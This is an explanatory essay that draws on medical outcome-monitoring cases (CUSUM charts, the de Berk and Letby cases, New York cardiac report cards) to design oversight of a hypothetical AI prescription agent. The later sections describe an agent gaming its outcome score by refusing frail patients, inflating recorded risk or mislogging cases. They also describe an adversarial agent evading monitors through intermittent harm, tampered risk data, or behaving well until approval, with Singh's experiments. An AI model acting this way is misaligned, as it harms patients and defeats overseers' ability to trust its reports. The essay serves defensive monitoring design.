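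An innocent explanation should account for the size of the excess as well as its existence. In West Sussex, 22% of all deaths occurred in nursing homes, so the five doctors would be expected to have about 32 deaths there. They had 94, which accounts for about 62 of their 110 excess deaths. Residential homes, which provide less medical care, probably account for much of the rest, since 62 of the doctors' patients died in them. One of the doctors had only five deaths in nursing homes but 27 in residential homes.

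The place of death is also evidence against murders like Shipman's, which mostly happened in patients' homes. Only 23 of the 257 patients died outside hospitals, hospices and care homes.

Two experienced family doctors then read the files of 153 patients whose death certificates the five doctors had signed. They found no evidence of malpractice, but in 39 cases neither reviewer would have signed the certificate based on the information in the file. Only one of those 39 files had adequate notes on the patient's final illness or most recent care, compared with 81% of the others. Billett and colleagues concluded that the problem was poor record-keeping. This is plausible, but missing records can't rule out malpractice.

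The file review also missed most of the deaths that had caused the alarm. The doctors had signed certificates for only 110 of their own 257 patients who died, and the other certificates in the review were for patients registered with other doctors. The reviewers knew which doctors were under suspicion and had no files from ordinary doctors for comparison. Billett and colleagues add that nobody knew what death rate to expect in a nursing home, so a "nursing-home effect" could include the effect of poor care. The doctors were very probably innocent, but the pattern of deaths is better evidence of that than the files are.

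### How often an alarm means harm

Most alarms are false when harm is rare, as with the regulator's 1,000 deployments. If three of the 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales were each murdering ten patients a year, the more sensitive chart from the 1,009-doctor study would probably catch all three, but it would flag about 880 doctors in total. A flagged doctor would therefore have about a 1 in 300 chance of being a murderer. Even if the chart produced a tenth as many false alarms, the chance would be only about 1 in 30.

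An alarm about an AI agent is more likely to reflect a real fault. With a threshold of 4, the prescription agent's chart raises about 2.6 false alarms in two years. If one real fault occurs in those two years and lasts long enough to trigger an alarm, about 28% of alarms will be real. If such a fault occurs every two months, about 82% will be. An operator that updates its agent often should therefore take an alarm more seriously than a health service should take one about a doctor. Most of the real alarms would still come from ordinary mistakes rather than from an agent trying to cause harm.

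### When a cluster of deaths becomes the proof

In 2001 a baby died unexpectedly at a children's hospital in The Hague. Staff noticed how often the nurse Lucia de Berk had been on duty when patients died or needed resuscitation, and the hospital reviewed earlier incidents on her shifts. *Statistics and Serial Killer Nurses* (2021) recounts that the police arrested her in 2001, she received a life sentence, and a court declared her innocent in 2010.

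At Lucia de Berk's first trial, a statistician put the chance that an innocent nurse would be present at so many incidents at 1 in 342 million. The statistician compared her shifts with everyone else's on each of three wards, calculated a probability for each ward, and multiplied the three together. That method makes almost anyone look guilty if they work on enough wards. A nurse with average results on 20 wards would get a probability of about 0.5 on each, and their product would be roughly 1 in a million. Later analyses that corrected the data and allowed for ordinary differences between nurses put the chance above 1 in 100.

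It would have been wrong to treat even a correct figure as the chance that de Berk was innocent, and the same confusion appears in NHS England's account of MOSS signals. The appeal court said its verdict did not depend on the calculation. But it accepted weaker evidence for some of the deaths because it considered others already proven, so the cluster still influenced the result.

The Dutch statistician Richard Gill, who helped to clear de Berk, says that investigators who start from a suspicious cluster may assume there is a murderer and look mainly for evidence that fits (*In a normal murder case, you actually have a body*, Leiden University, 2023). In most murder cases, investigators know that someone was killed and have to find out who did it, but when a case starts from a cluster, they must also establish whether anyone was killed at all (Green, Gill and colleagues, *Healthcare serial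 killer or coincidence?*, a 2022 report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society). The Society asks all parties in such cases to consult professional statisticians and use only properly qualified experts (*RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical "murder" cases*).

Suppose a nurse works 40% of a ward's shifts, and 50 patients collapse for natural reasons. About 20 of them will collapse on her shifts. If investigators examine only those 20 and call 15 suspicious, their table will show her present at all 15 suspicious events. If someone had chosen 15 events without knowing who was on duty, the chance that she was present at all of them would be only about one in a million. The table would look the same either way, so it means little unless we know how the investigators chose the events.

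This is an issue in the dispute over Lucy Letby, an English neonatal nurse. In 2023 a jury convicted her of murdering seven babies and of seven counts of attempted murder, and a second jury convicted her of another attempted murder in 2024. The prosecution showed a table of suspicious events, and she had been on duty for all of them. According to The Justice Gap, a British legal magazine, the doctor and journalist Phil Hammond reported at least 35 other deaths and collapses that the table should have included. He also reported ten deaths while Letby was off duty.

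Besides the table, the prosecution relied on medical experts who testified that someone had deliberately harmed the babies, on blood tests that it said showed insulin poisoning, and on notes that Letby had written. The Court of Appeal twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024. In February 2025 a panel of medical experts working with her defence said it had found no medical evidence of murder, and attributed the deaths to natural causes or poor care. Her lawyers applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a conviction back to the Court of Appeal. At the end of 2025 the convictions stood and the Commission was still considering the case.

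The separate Thirlwall Inquiry covers whether people should have raised concerns about hospital data earlier, but not whether the trial used statistics properly, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case*. The shift table can't settle the dispute over the convictions, though better medical evidence could.

### Open or confidential

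The Northern Ireland pilot investigated openly, sending each practice its own charts and inviting staff to workshops. Most who attended supported the idea of monitoring but worried about publication. Openness helps investigators because the people under investigation often know what caused the alarm, as the two doctors with nursing-home patients did. But it could also give a guilty doctor the chance to offer a false explanation or alter the records.

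Scotland's joint-replacement programme shows how an open system can still put pressure on people to answer. The programme, which Mohammed describes, charts complications for about 300 surgeons. When a surgeon's CUSUM total reaches 2, the surgeon must review the cases and return an action plan co-signed by another doctor. A committee grades the plan without knowing whose it is. If the surgeon doesn't reply, or twice gives an unsatisfactory answer, the committee tells the hospital's chief executive. Every surgeon has complied, and their replies have become faster and more thorough.

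The programme resets the chart to zero once the committee receives an explanation, which would be risky for detecting quiet harm. A difficult case mix can count as a good explanation, so a surgeon with a plausible explanation for every alarm could keep having the chart reset. England's regulator showed a similar tendency, pursuing 79% of first alerts but only 44% of alerts from trusts that had already had one for the same condition within a year. An operator should keep a second running total that is not reset when an alarm is explained.

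The conflict between openness and secrecy is easier to manage with software. Within minutes of an alarm, the operator can save a complete copy of the agent's logs, prompts, settings and model version before telling anyone. The engineers and clinicians can then investigate openly, because nobody can destroy the evidence. The operator should still avoid looking for someone to blame, because an engineer who expects punishment may not mention a change they made recently.

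### Whether acting on charts reduces harm

The best evidence on whether investigations lead to better care comes from a French trial by Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020), reported in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*. They randomly assigned 40 surgical departments either to receive control charts or to continue as usual, and analysed 155,362 digestive operations from two years before the programme and two years during it.

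Every quarter, the 20 departments with charts received new ones showing deaths, intensive-care stays, repeat operations and severe complications. They posted the charts in the operating room and discussed them at team meetings. In each department, a surgeon and a colleague led the work, kept a log of changes and attended three days of training.

| | Before | During the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Major adverse events, departments with charts | 10.9% | 11.1% |
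| Major adverse events, other departments | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Deaths, departments with charts | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Deaths, other departments | 1.6% | 1.7% |

After adjustment for the patients' risks, the charts reduced major adverse events by 0.9 percentage points relative to the other departments, or one event for every 114 patients (plausible range 70 to 280). Duclos and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented 362 major adverse events and 93 deaths, though the range for deaths is 2 to 183. The unadjusted rate of adverse events rose slightly even in the departments with charts, so the trial would not have shown the benefit without a control group.

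The trial tested a whole programme, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from responding to alarms. The typical department had only three signals in two years, some of them for improvements, yet the departments recorded an average of 20 changes to care each. Regular meetings and extra attention may therefore explain much of the benefit. Departments that followed the programme more closely improved more, but they may have been better organised anyway. All 40 were among the first to volunteer, so less willing departments might benefit less.

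For the prescription agent, this suggests that someone should review the chart regularly even when it raises no alarm. Displaying the agent's results won't make it more careful, so any benefit has to come from the changes its operator makes.

### The same checks for an AI agent

The pyramid needs only small changes for the prescription agent.

| Level | What the operator should check |
|---|---|
| Data | Duplicate, late or missing hospital records, or a hospital that now records planned visits as unplanned |
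| Case mix | New nursing homes, a flu outbreak, or clinics that have started sending sicker patients |
| Structure | The system prompt, the drug database, and the software that gives the agent each patient's history |
| Process | The rules for renewing a prescription, refusing it or passing it to a doctor |
| Carer | The model version |

The doctors who handle a random 10% of requests help test the case-mix explanation. The patients they handle in a month would normally make about 30 hospital visits. If flu had doubled the rate for everyone, there would be about 60, which is easy to notice. If flu had raised the rate by only a fifth, there would be about 36, which could easily be chance.

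In medicine, investigators consider the individual clinician only after ruling out other explanations. The operator of an AI agent should instead test the model while checking the data, because faulty updates are common and testing a model doesn't damage anyone's career.

The operator can also run experiments that are impossible with a doctor, such as giving last month's requests to last year's model.

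The operator runs the current and previous versions on the same stored requests and compares their decisions. Suppose they differ on 600 of a month's 30,000 requests. If the patients in those 600 requests had an average risk, about six of them would normally have gone to hospital. If 60 did, the update probably caused most of the excess, but if only six did, the operator should look for another cause. The operator should also run the previous version twice, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If those two runs differ on 400 requests, the update did not cause most of the 600 differences.

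A replay takes hours and exposes no patients to harm, but it works only if the operator has stored the agent's exact inputs, including the outputs of its tools. It shows how the decisions changed but cannot show what would have happened to the patients under the other decision. Clinicians should therefore review the cases where the versions disagree, without knowing which version made which decision.

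The operator can **roll back the update** by returning every patient to the previous version. This is a good way to protect patients, but a poor way to find the cause. If the rate stays high among new patients, either the update wasn't the cause or the older version has the same fault. If the rate falls, that is only weak evidence against the update. An alarm usually follows an unusually bad run, so even a harmless agent's results will tend to return to normal afterwards, whatever the operator does. Another cause, such as a flu outbreak, may also end in the same month.

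Investigators can randomly assign half of the new requests to the suspect version and half to another version or a different model. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in outcomes must come from the versions. If the suspect version has doubled the odds of a visit, a test with about 2,400 patients per group has an 80% chance of detecting it. That test takes five days of requests and another 30 days for the outcomes, and the suspect version would cause about 24 excess visits. Detecting a rise to only 1.2% would take 85 days of requests, as in the trial against doctors.

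| Test | Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The versions make the same decisions | The update isn't the cause, though both versions may share a fault |
| Replay | They differ, and the excess visits are among those patients | The update is probably the cause |
| Rollback | The rate stays high | The cause is something else, or the older version shares it |
| Rollback | The rate falls | The update, a temporary outside cause, or chance |
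| Random swap | Only the new version has a high rate | The new version is the cause |
| Random swap | Both versions have a high rate | An outside cause or a shared fault |

The operator can test the software around the model in the same way, by replaying requests with the old prompt or drug database and changing nothing else. A similar comparison helped Anthropic investigate problems with Claude Code, since developers who used the same models without Claude Code's software had no trouble.

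### Deciding in advance what an alarm suspends

English hospitals that reviewed patients' notes after an alert took a median of 364 days to finish investigating. If the prescription agent kept working that long at a rate of 1.2%, it would cause about 730 excess visits. After an alarm, the people who built the agent will also have strong reasons to believe the first innocent explanation they find. Before launch, the operator should therefore write down what each alarm will suspend, and give the decision to someone outside the team that built the agent.

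A reasonable set of rules for the chart tuned to a 20% rise would be:

- When the total reaches 2, save a copy of everything, postpone further updates and start the automatic data checks.
- When it reaches 4, replay the past month's requests within a day, send the highest-risk patients to doctors, and have clinicians start reading files.
- If the replay points to the update, or nobody has explained most of the excess within two weeks, return all patients to the previous version.
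- If the rate is still high among patients handled after the rollback, suspend the agent.
- If the separate chart of deaths raises an alarm, suspend the agent at once and investigate afterwards.

Suspending the agent has its own risks. Doctors would need about 83 hours a day to handle 1,000 daily renewals at five minutes each, and patients who can't get their blood-pressure tablets may also end up in hospital. Before launch, the operator needs to arrange for doctors to take over renewals during a suspension, or it will be reluctant to suspend the agent when it should.

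The chart may also keep rising for a month after a successful rollback, because results will still be arriving for patients the faulty version handled. The operator should start a second chart on the day of the rollback and judge the restored version only by the patients it handled.

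## How surgeons responded to being measured: the cardiac report cards

Outcome charts can mislead when the people being measured change their behaviour in response. A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating better, but also by turning away risky patients or recording the same patients as sicker. Researchers have argued for thirty years about how much of each happened after New York State began publishing death rates for heart surgery.

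### How the death rates became public

In 1986 the federal agency that ran Medicare began publishing hospitals' death rates. Normand and Shahian (2007) recount in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* that the agency adjusted so poorly for patients' risk that a hospice showed up with a high death rate.

According to Hannan, who helped design New York's system, the state's health commissioner saw data in 1988 showing that death rates after heart surgery had differed widely between hospitals for years. It wasn't clear whether some hospitals gave worse care or just had sicker patients. So in 1989, to compare hospitals more fairly, the state started a registry of each patient's risk factors and outcome. In the first six months of that year, hospitals' unadjusted death rates after open-heart surgery ranged from 2.2% to 14.3%.

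In December 1990, New York published each hospital's risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery, in which a surgeon creates a new route for blood around a blocked artery in the heart. The newspaper Newsday sued the state to obtain death rates by provider. According to McLean's *The Impact of Provider-specific Report Cards on Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Volume*, the two sides settled, and New York then passed a law defining which figures on hospitals and surgeons it would release. Rates for individual surgeons became public in 1991, or in 1992 by another account. Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

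This kind of risk-adjusted rate is the number of deaths divided by the expected number, multiplied by the state's overall death rate. Suppose 4 of a surgeon's 100 patients die, the expected number is 3, and the state's rate is 3%. The surgeon's adjusted rate is 4%. If the surgeon's office then records more risk factors and the expected number rises to 4, the adjusted rate falls to 3%, even though the number of deaths is the same.

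Something like this happened across the state. Between 1989 and 1992, the share of New York bypass patients who died in hospital fell from 3.52% to 2.78%, a drop of about a fifth. The risk-adjusted death rate fell further, from 4.17% to 2.45%, or 41%, because patients' average recorded risk rose by about a third over those three years. So roughly half of the celebrated 41% improvement depends on whether patients were actually that much sicker.

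### Sicker patients or fuller records

Green and Wintfeld (1995) doubted it. They found large increases in the share of patients recorded as having various risk factors. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) summarises these findings.

| Recorded risk factor | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
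| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina (chest pain at rest or getting worse) | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Weak pumping by the heart | 18.9% | 22.2% |

Reported kidney failure among heart patients rose sevenfold in two years, and the true rate can't have risen that much. Green and Wintfeld suggested that some hospitals had exaggerated their patients' risks. Mark Chassin and other officials replied that the state had changed its definitions, that hospitals had recorded too few of their patients' risks in 1989, and that the figures stabilized once the state corrected this.

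The reply is a reasonable defence of the hospitals' honesty but supports the 41% figure less well. If hospitals under-recorded risk in 1989, the risk model predicted too few deaths that year, and the adjusted death rate was too high. Better record-keeping would then have produced much of the apparent improvement without anyone cheating.

Hannan and colleagues, who worked with the registry, found that some hospitals had inflated risk factors and others had left out patients who died. When Massachusetts prepared its first report card, on 4,603 bypass operations in 2002, three senior surgeons checked 724 charts and made 835 changes. Many of the errors they corrected were probably unintentional.

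Audits matter most for rare risk factors that carry heavy weight. In 2005 Massachusetts added a "compassionate use" category to its risk model for angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a balloon. The category covered patients in a coma, for example, or still receiving heart massage. About 70% of them died, compared with 4.5% of other patients with severe heart attacks or shock. One patient wrongly placed in the category could therefore add about 0.65 expected deaths to a hospital's total. In 2009 reviewers accepted 91 of the 128 cases that hospitals submitted.

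Surgeons could also keep an operation off the report card. If the state published results only for bypass surgery on its own, a surgeon who feared a bad outcome could add a minor repair, such as closing a small hole between two chambers of the heart, and the case would count as "bypass plus other". Massachusetts closed this loophole by ruling that a bypass with that repair still counted as a bypass.

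### Which patients surgeons turned away

Surgeons said they had become more selective. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) reports that 67% of New York heart surgeons in a survey admitted refusing at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year because of the report cards. Normand and Shahian give 62% for the same survey. The surgeons were also more willing to accept a patient with a torn aorta than an equally risky bypass patient, and the state didn't publish results for torn aorta operations. In Pennsylvania, 63% of surgeons said they were less willing to operate on the sickest patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them.

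Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used Medicare records for 1987 to 1994 to study what happened to the patients, which surveys can't show. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They measured how sick patients were by hospital spending on each patient in the year before the operation or heart attack, a figure that surgeons couldn't change by filling in a form differently.

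They also looked at all 1.77 million elderly people admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons choose their bypass patients, but a heart attack is an emergency and the patient usually goes to the nearest hospital. If only the bypass patients became healthier, selection is the likely reason. The table shows how average prior spending changed between 1990 and 1994.

| States | Bypass patients | Heart attack patients |
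|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | −7.0% | +8.5% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | −1.6% | +8.6% |
| All states except New York and Pennsylvania | +0.1% | +9.4% |

In the full analysis, illness severity among bypass patients in the two states fell by about 4–5% relative to other states. Heart attack patients there became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but all the increase was among those who had not been in hospital the year before.

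The estimated effect on deaths depends on which patients are counted. Among people who had a bypass, deaths within a year fell by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points relative to other states. Among everyone who had a heart attack, deaths rose by about 0.45 points, though this could be chance. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the estimated rise was 0.35 or 0.82 points, depending on when the report cards are assumed to have taken effect, and only the larger figure was statistically significant. These sicker patients also returned to hospital with heart failure more often, by about two percentage points. The published statistic improved even though heart attack patients as a whole did no better and some probably did worse.

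One clear benefit was that teaching hospitals in the two states took on a larger share of the sickest heart attack patients, whom they may have been better able to treat.

Dranove and colleagues' estimate of the harm is less secure than their evidence of selection. Prior spending is a crude measure of illness, since about 70% of heart attack patients had none. The size of the harm is also hard to explain. Bypass surgery among the sicker patients hardly changed in the main comparison, and angioplasty fell by 1.5 to 1.7 per 100 patients. Even if every missed angioplasty had led to a readmission for heart failure, those readmissions wouldn't account for two extra per 100. Delays in treatment may explain the rest, but so might some other change in the two states.

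Later studies of angioplasty found a similar pattern. One compared heart attack patients in New York and Massachusetts with those in six neighbouring states without report cards, from 2005 to 2011. Patients in the reporting states were less likely to have angioplasty. Those who had it were less likely to die than similar patients elsewhere, but the odds of death among all heart attack patients were 21% higher in the reporting states. Another study, which included Pennsylvania and compared different states, found less angioplasty in the reporting states but similar overall death rates. Shahian and colleagues conclude that surgeons and cardiologists sometimes withhold treatment because of public reporting, and that the evidence is much stronger for angioplasty than for bypass surgery.

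Better risk adjustment may reduce the problem. In Massachusetts, the share of angioplasty patients who were in shock fell from 2.28% to 1.29% in the two years after public reporting began, then rose to 1.7% after the state added the compassionate-use category. Doctors seem to have accepted more desperate cases once the risk model adjusted for them, but hospitals could also exaggerate how many of their patients belonged in the new category.

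### A wider racial gap

Rachel Werner and colleagues compared access to bypass surgery in New York and other states before and after the report cards. The gap between white and Black patients' rates of surgery widened by 2.0 percentage points more in New York than in the other states (plausible range 0.7 to 3.4). The gap between white and Hispanic patients widened by 3.4 points (0.8 to 5.9).

This could have happened without anyone intending it. A surgeon worried about risks missing from the state's model may rely on a general impression of how a patient will do, and that impression can be correlated with race or poverty. The change couldn't have appeared in the report card, because it covered only patients who had surgery.

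### Surgeons who stopped operating

The report cards may also have led some of the worst-rated surgeons to stop doing bypass surgery. Jha and Epstein studied New York's records from 1989 to 2002. After a report card came out, 20% of surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped performing bypass surgery in the state, compared with 5% of the others, according to MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share*.

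These departures could have saved lives. Patients of the bottom tenth of surgeons had a risk-adjusted death rate of 3.20%, twice the 1.58% for patients of the top tenth. But the ratings may not explain all the departures. The 31 surgeons who left had a median age of 61, and 10 of the 18 who answered questions said the report card hadn't influenced them. Of the 25 whom the researchers traced, nine were still doing bypass operations outside New York. Any excess deaths among those surgeons' patients would still have happened, but New York's figures would no longer have included them.

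### The case for the report cards

The programme's defenders have strong evidence that deaths really fell. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reported that between 1987 and 1992, deaths after bypass surgery dropped by 33% among New York's Medicare patients and by 19% nationally, and that by 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state. The figures come from a study by Peterson and colleagues that used Medicare data, so New York's registry can't have distorted them.

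Sending the riskiest patients out of state, which critics suggested New York had done, seems to explain at most part of the fall in its death rate from bypass surgery. The Cleveland Clinic in Ohio received about 96 New York bypass patients a year between 1989 and 1993, up from 61 a year in the preceding period, and they were sicker than its other patients. But they made up 0.65% of all New Yorkers who had the operation. Even if all 35 extra patients a year would have died in New York, the state's death rate would have been about 0.24 percentage points higher, a third of the actual fall. The increase also began before the first report card. The share of elderly New York bypass patients who left the state for the surgery fell from at least 12.5% before the report cards to 11.3% in 1992.

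Chassin and colleagues also argued that surgeons weren't avoiding hard cases, because the number of high-risk patients who had a bypass in New York rose by 73% between 1990 and 1992. This is weaker evidence, since "high-risk" depended on the same recorded risk factors that Green and Wintfeld distrusted. The share of New York's elderly bypass patients who were over 80 also rose, from 7% in 1987 to 11% in 1992, which is harder to dismiss because a hospital can't easily exaggerate a patient's age. But surgeons elsewhere were operating on more old people too.

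The best argument against refusing high-risk patients is that doing so would have done little to improve a surgeon's rating. Of the 3,281 New York patients with a predicted risk of at least 7.5%, 15.9% died, compared with 2.0% of the rest. After risk adjustment, the rates were almost equal, at 2.94% and 3.02%, so on average the model made enough allowance for hard cases. That may not reassure a surgeon who performs 100 operations a year, because two unlucky deaths can ruin a rating even if the model adjusts perfectly for risk.

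New York's fall in deaths doesn't show that publication helped, because deaths fell about as much in northern New England, where hospitals shared their results confidentially. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, by Ghali, Ash and colleagues, made a similar comparison with Massachusetts, which had no report card at the time, and Normand and Shahian say the difference was small. Hospitals may improve when they see their own results, whether or not the public sees them. In support of New York's programme, the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative* says that giving hospitals and doctors their own data lets them find ways to improve, and the state still publishes the reports every year.

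Cutler and two co-authors found that New York hospitals with poor ratings lost some of their healthier patients to competitors and later improved, though some of the improvement was probably a return to normal after an unlucky year.

Recent reviews remain divided. Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, examined two decades of research across medicine and found that the effects varied between clinical areas. In one study they cover, death rates fell by 0.21 percentage points every six months in Cleveland, which had report cards, and by 0.18 points in the rest of Ohio, a difference that could easily be chance. In another, deaths after discharge rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points for five conditions. For three of these, including heart attacks, deaths within 30 days barely changed, which suggests that many patients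 who would have died in the hospital died elsewhere instead. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026) calls the avoidance of risky patients the most consistently documented side effect of public reporting, and credits it with modest improvements in some outcomes.

Care probably did improve under New York's report cards, but by less than the adjusted rates implied. The confidential programme in New England may have improved care as much while giving surgeons less incentive to turn patients away.

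### How an AI agent could drift the same way

These surgeons weren't trying to harm anyone. One who declined a frail patient may have thought the operation too dangerous, and a hospital that recorded more kidney disease may have been correcting old mistakes in its records. An AI agent could likewise improve its figures without improving its care or intending to mislead.

Training on outcomes is the most direct way for an agent to learn to avoid high-risk patients. If the operator rewards the prescription agent whenever a patient whose drug it has renewed stays out of hospital, training will favour both careful prescribing and refusing anyone who seems frail, because both tend to precede that reward. The operator could produce the same drift without training on outcomes, by trying ten versions of the agent and keeping the one with the lowest adjusted rate. That version may be the safest, or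 it may just refuse difficult patients more often than the others do.

**Declining hard cases.** In the earlier frailty example, a tenth of patients had a high risk that the model missed. The agent might detect signs of frailty in the wording of patients' messages. If it refused half of the frail patients, the rate among completed renewals would fall from 1% to 0.84%. A fault that raised every patient's risk by a fifth would then bring the rate back to 1.01%, so the fault would not show on a chart of completed renewals.

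Counting every request, as in the earlier checklist, guards against this. The operator should also compare the refused patients' hospital visits with the number the risk model predicted. If they go to hospital three or four times as often as predicted, either the agent is responding to a risk that the model leaves out, or the refusals are doing harm. Comparing refusal rates by age, race and income would help reveal a gap like the one in New York.

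Handing hard cases to people can be good care, just as going to teaching hospitals may have helped the sickest heart patients. It can also be a way to keep bad outcomes off the agent's record. The agent's own rate of bad outcomes falls in both cases, so the operator should rely on the lottery described earlier, which keeps patients in the agent's group even if the agent passes them on. If the agent is passing on the right patients, that group should do at least as well as the one sent straight to doctors.

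**Describing patients as riskier.** In the risk model used earlier, a heart failure diagnosis doubles the odds of a hospital visit. If the agent wrongly added that diagnosis to one patient in five, expected monthly visits would rise from 300 to about 360, enough to hide the faulty update completely. Calculating risk only from facts recorded before the request helps at first, but patients return for more renewals, and a diagnosis the agent added in March will count as a previously recorded fact in June.

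The operator should therefore compare how often the agent and the doctors add *new* diagnoses. If doctors added heart failure to 1% of their 3,000 patients in a month and the agent added it to 2% of its 27,000, the difference would be nearly four standard deviations. Clinicians could then review a sample of the records without knowing who wrote them, much as the Massachusetts surgeons checked charts.

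The other responses in medicine have rough equivalents too.

| In medicine | What could happen with the agent | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals left out patients who had died | The agent logs a difficult request as a general enquiry | Compare the chart's list of cases with a log the agent can't edit |
| Surgeons could add a minor repair to move a case off the report card | The agent switches a patient to a drug that the chart doesn't cover | Fix the list of cases when the request arrives, whatever drug the patient ends up with |
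| Deaths moved from before discharge to after it | The agent advises patients to wait, and some visits fall after day 30 | Count visits on days 31–60 as well |
| Some surgeons left New York and operated elsewhere | The operator withdraws a version with poor figures and uses it in another state | Track each version everywhere it runs, and keep its old cases in the total |

Surgeons may refuse a patient whose risk a risk model has estimated correctly, because they fear the damage from a single death. An agent trained on its average score would gain nothing by refusing such a patient. It would gain only by refusing patients it can tell are riskier than the model predicts, so each improvement in the model would leave it fewer chances to raise its score this way.

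The operator can also repeat the comparison from the New York survey as an experiment. The operator takes stored requests from before and after the outcome training, pairs patients of equal risk, and gives the agent one set of requests that count towards its score and another that don't. If the trained version refuses or hands over more of the patients who count than of those who don't, and the older version doesn't, the training has probably taught it to protect its score. The test should work on an agent that has drifted into this behaviour, because it has no reason to act differently when someone is checking, unlike an agent that deliberately conceals harm.

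## What an adversarial agent could still hide

Unlike an agent that has only drifted into bad habits, an adversarial agent could time its harm, influence the records, or cause a kind of harm that nobody counts. The mathematics behind the charts would still be correct, but it would no longer describe the monitored agent.

### Five assumptions behind a chart

| Assumption | What the operator loses if it fails | Safeguard that restores part of it |
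|---|---|---|
| Harm continues once it begins | The expected detection delay | A second total that never resets |
| The agent doesn't influence the risk data | A valid expected rate, and so any meaning in the alarm or its absence | Risk facts fixed before the agent's first contact with the patient, and random assignment |
| Someone else records the outcomes | Any limit on excess harm | Hospital and death records, with regular checks for missing cases |
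| The comparator is independent | The ability to read a difference between groups as the agent's effect | Doctors who don't see the agent's advice |
| The harm shows in the outcome counted | Any limit on that harm | More outcomes, broader outcomes, and someone who reads complaints |

A CUSUM has trouble detecting harm that stops and starts because its running total resets. Suppose the prescription agent's rate rises to 1.2% for four days in every month, causing about 96 excess visits a year. On the chart tuned to a 20% rise, the total gains about 0.8 in a typical bad spell and loses it again within five days. A total that never resets would keep the evidence, but 96 excess visits is only 1.6 standard deviations of the yearly count. Starting a new chart for each version of the agent also discards evidence, much as a doctor who was killing patients could avoid detection by moving to another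 practice.

Random spot checks alone can miss a short spell of harm. If harm occurs in a single four-day spell and the operator thoroughly reviews 12 random days a year, it will miss the spell 88% of the time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies a related problem where an inspector has a fixed number of visits and the other side can count them. The inspector does better by committing to a strategy in advance. It makes sense for an AI operator to announce that checks happen at random, keep the dates secret, and avoid a fixed quota that can run out.

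If the agent can alter the risk data, a chart can look normal however much harm the agent does. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem because it doesn't need the risk data, but it takes months instead of weeks to detect a rise to 1.2%.

Missing outcomes are just as damaging. If one hospital visit in six never reached the chart, a true rate of 1.2% would look like 1%. The operator can easily check for this by taking 25 visits from the hospital's own admissions list and looking for them on the chart. If a sixth of visits were unrecorded, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the 25 was missing from the chart.

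A comparison group gradually becomes less useful as it becomes less independent of the agent. Suppose the doctors in the comparison group see the agent's recommendations and pick up half of its harmful habits. The rate among their patients rises to 1.1%, and the number of patients needed in each group to detect the harm grows from 42,700 to about 178,000.

### When approval is final

Many products have to pass a test and then face little further checking. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Inderjeet Singh of Fujitsu Research of Europe proved that no test can make this arrangement safe against a system that waits until after the test to misbehave. Some carmakers used the same strategy when they fitted cars with devices that kept emissions within limits during official tests but not on the road.

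The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose a harmful system behaves exactly like a normal one until approval. Any set of test results is then equally probable for both systems, so the test approves both equally often.
2. A useful test has to approve most normal systems. If it refuses a normal system with probability g, it approves the harmful one with probability 1 − g.
3. Once monitoring stops, the harmful system can cause bad outcomes at a rate v instead of the normal rate p.

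Over H later cases, the expected excess is therefore:

expected excess harms = H(v − p)(1 − g)

Suppose the prescription agent handles H = 365,000 requests a year, with v = 1.2%, p = 1% and g = 5%. The expected excess is 365,000 × 0.002 × 0.95, or about 694 hospital visits in one year and twice that over two years.

A stricter test would still have a 95% chance of approving an agent that waits until after the test to cause harm. To distinguish a rate of 1% from 1.2% with a 5% chance of error either way, any test needs an average of at least 14,800 patients when the agent is normal. The operator would have to raise that average to at least 72,300 to cut the chance of approving an agent that is harmful throughout the test from 5% to one in a million.

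The result holds only if the system matches everything the tester can observe, not just the rate of bad outcomes. The system must also know when it has been approved and still be able to cause harm afterwards, and the approval must be irreversible. Singh considered an outsider interfering with a normal system, but the calculation is the same if the agent itself is adversarial.

Singh also measured the effect on AI agents doing simulated banking tasks. All 48 test histories ended in approval. Each then continued in two versions, one with interference and one without, and both received the same four tasks. Security violations occurred in 96 of the 192 tasks with interference and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it.

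Hiding the moment of approval would reduce the harm but not prevent it. In another of Singh's experiments, a language model instructed to cause violations had to guess whether the test was over. With no useful clue, it caused an average of 1.41 violations per run in the eight tasks after approval, whereas it could have caused about four if it had known exactly when the test ended. With a clue that was right 80% of the time, it caused 2.07, though missing results make the size of the increase from 1.41 uncertain.

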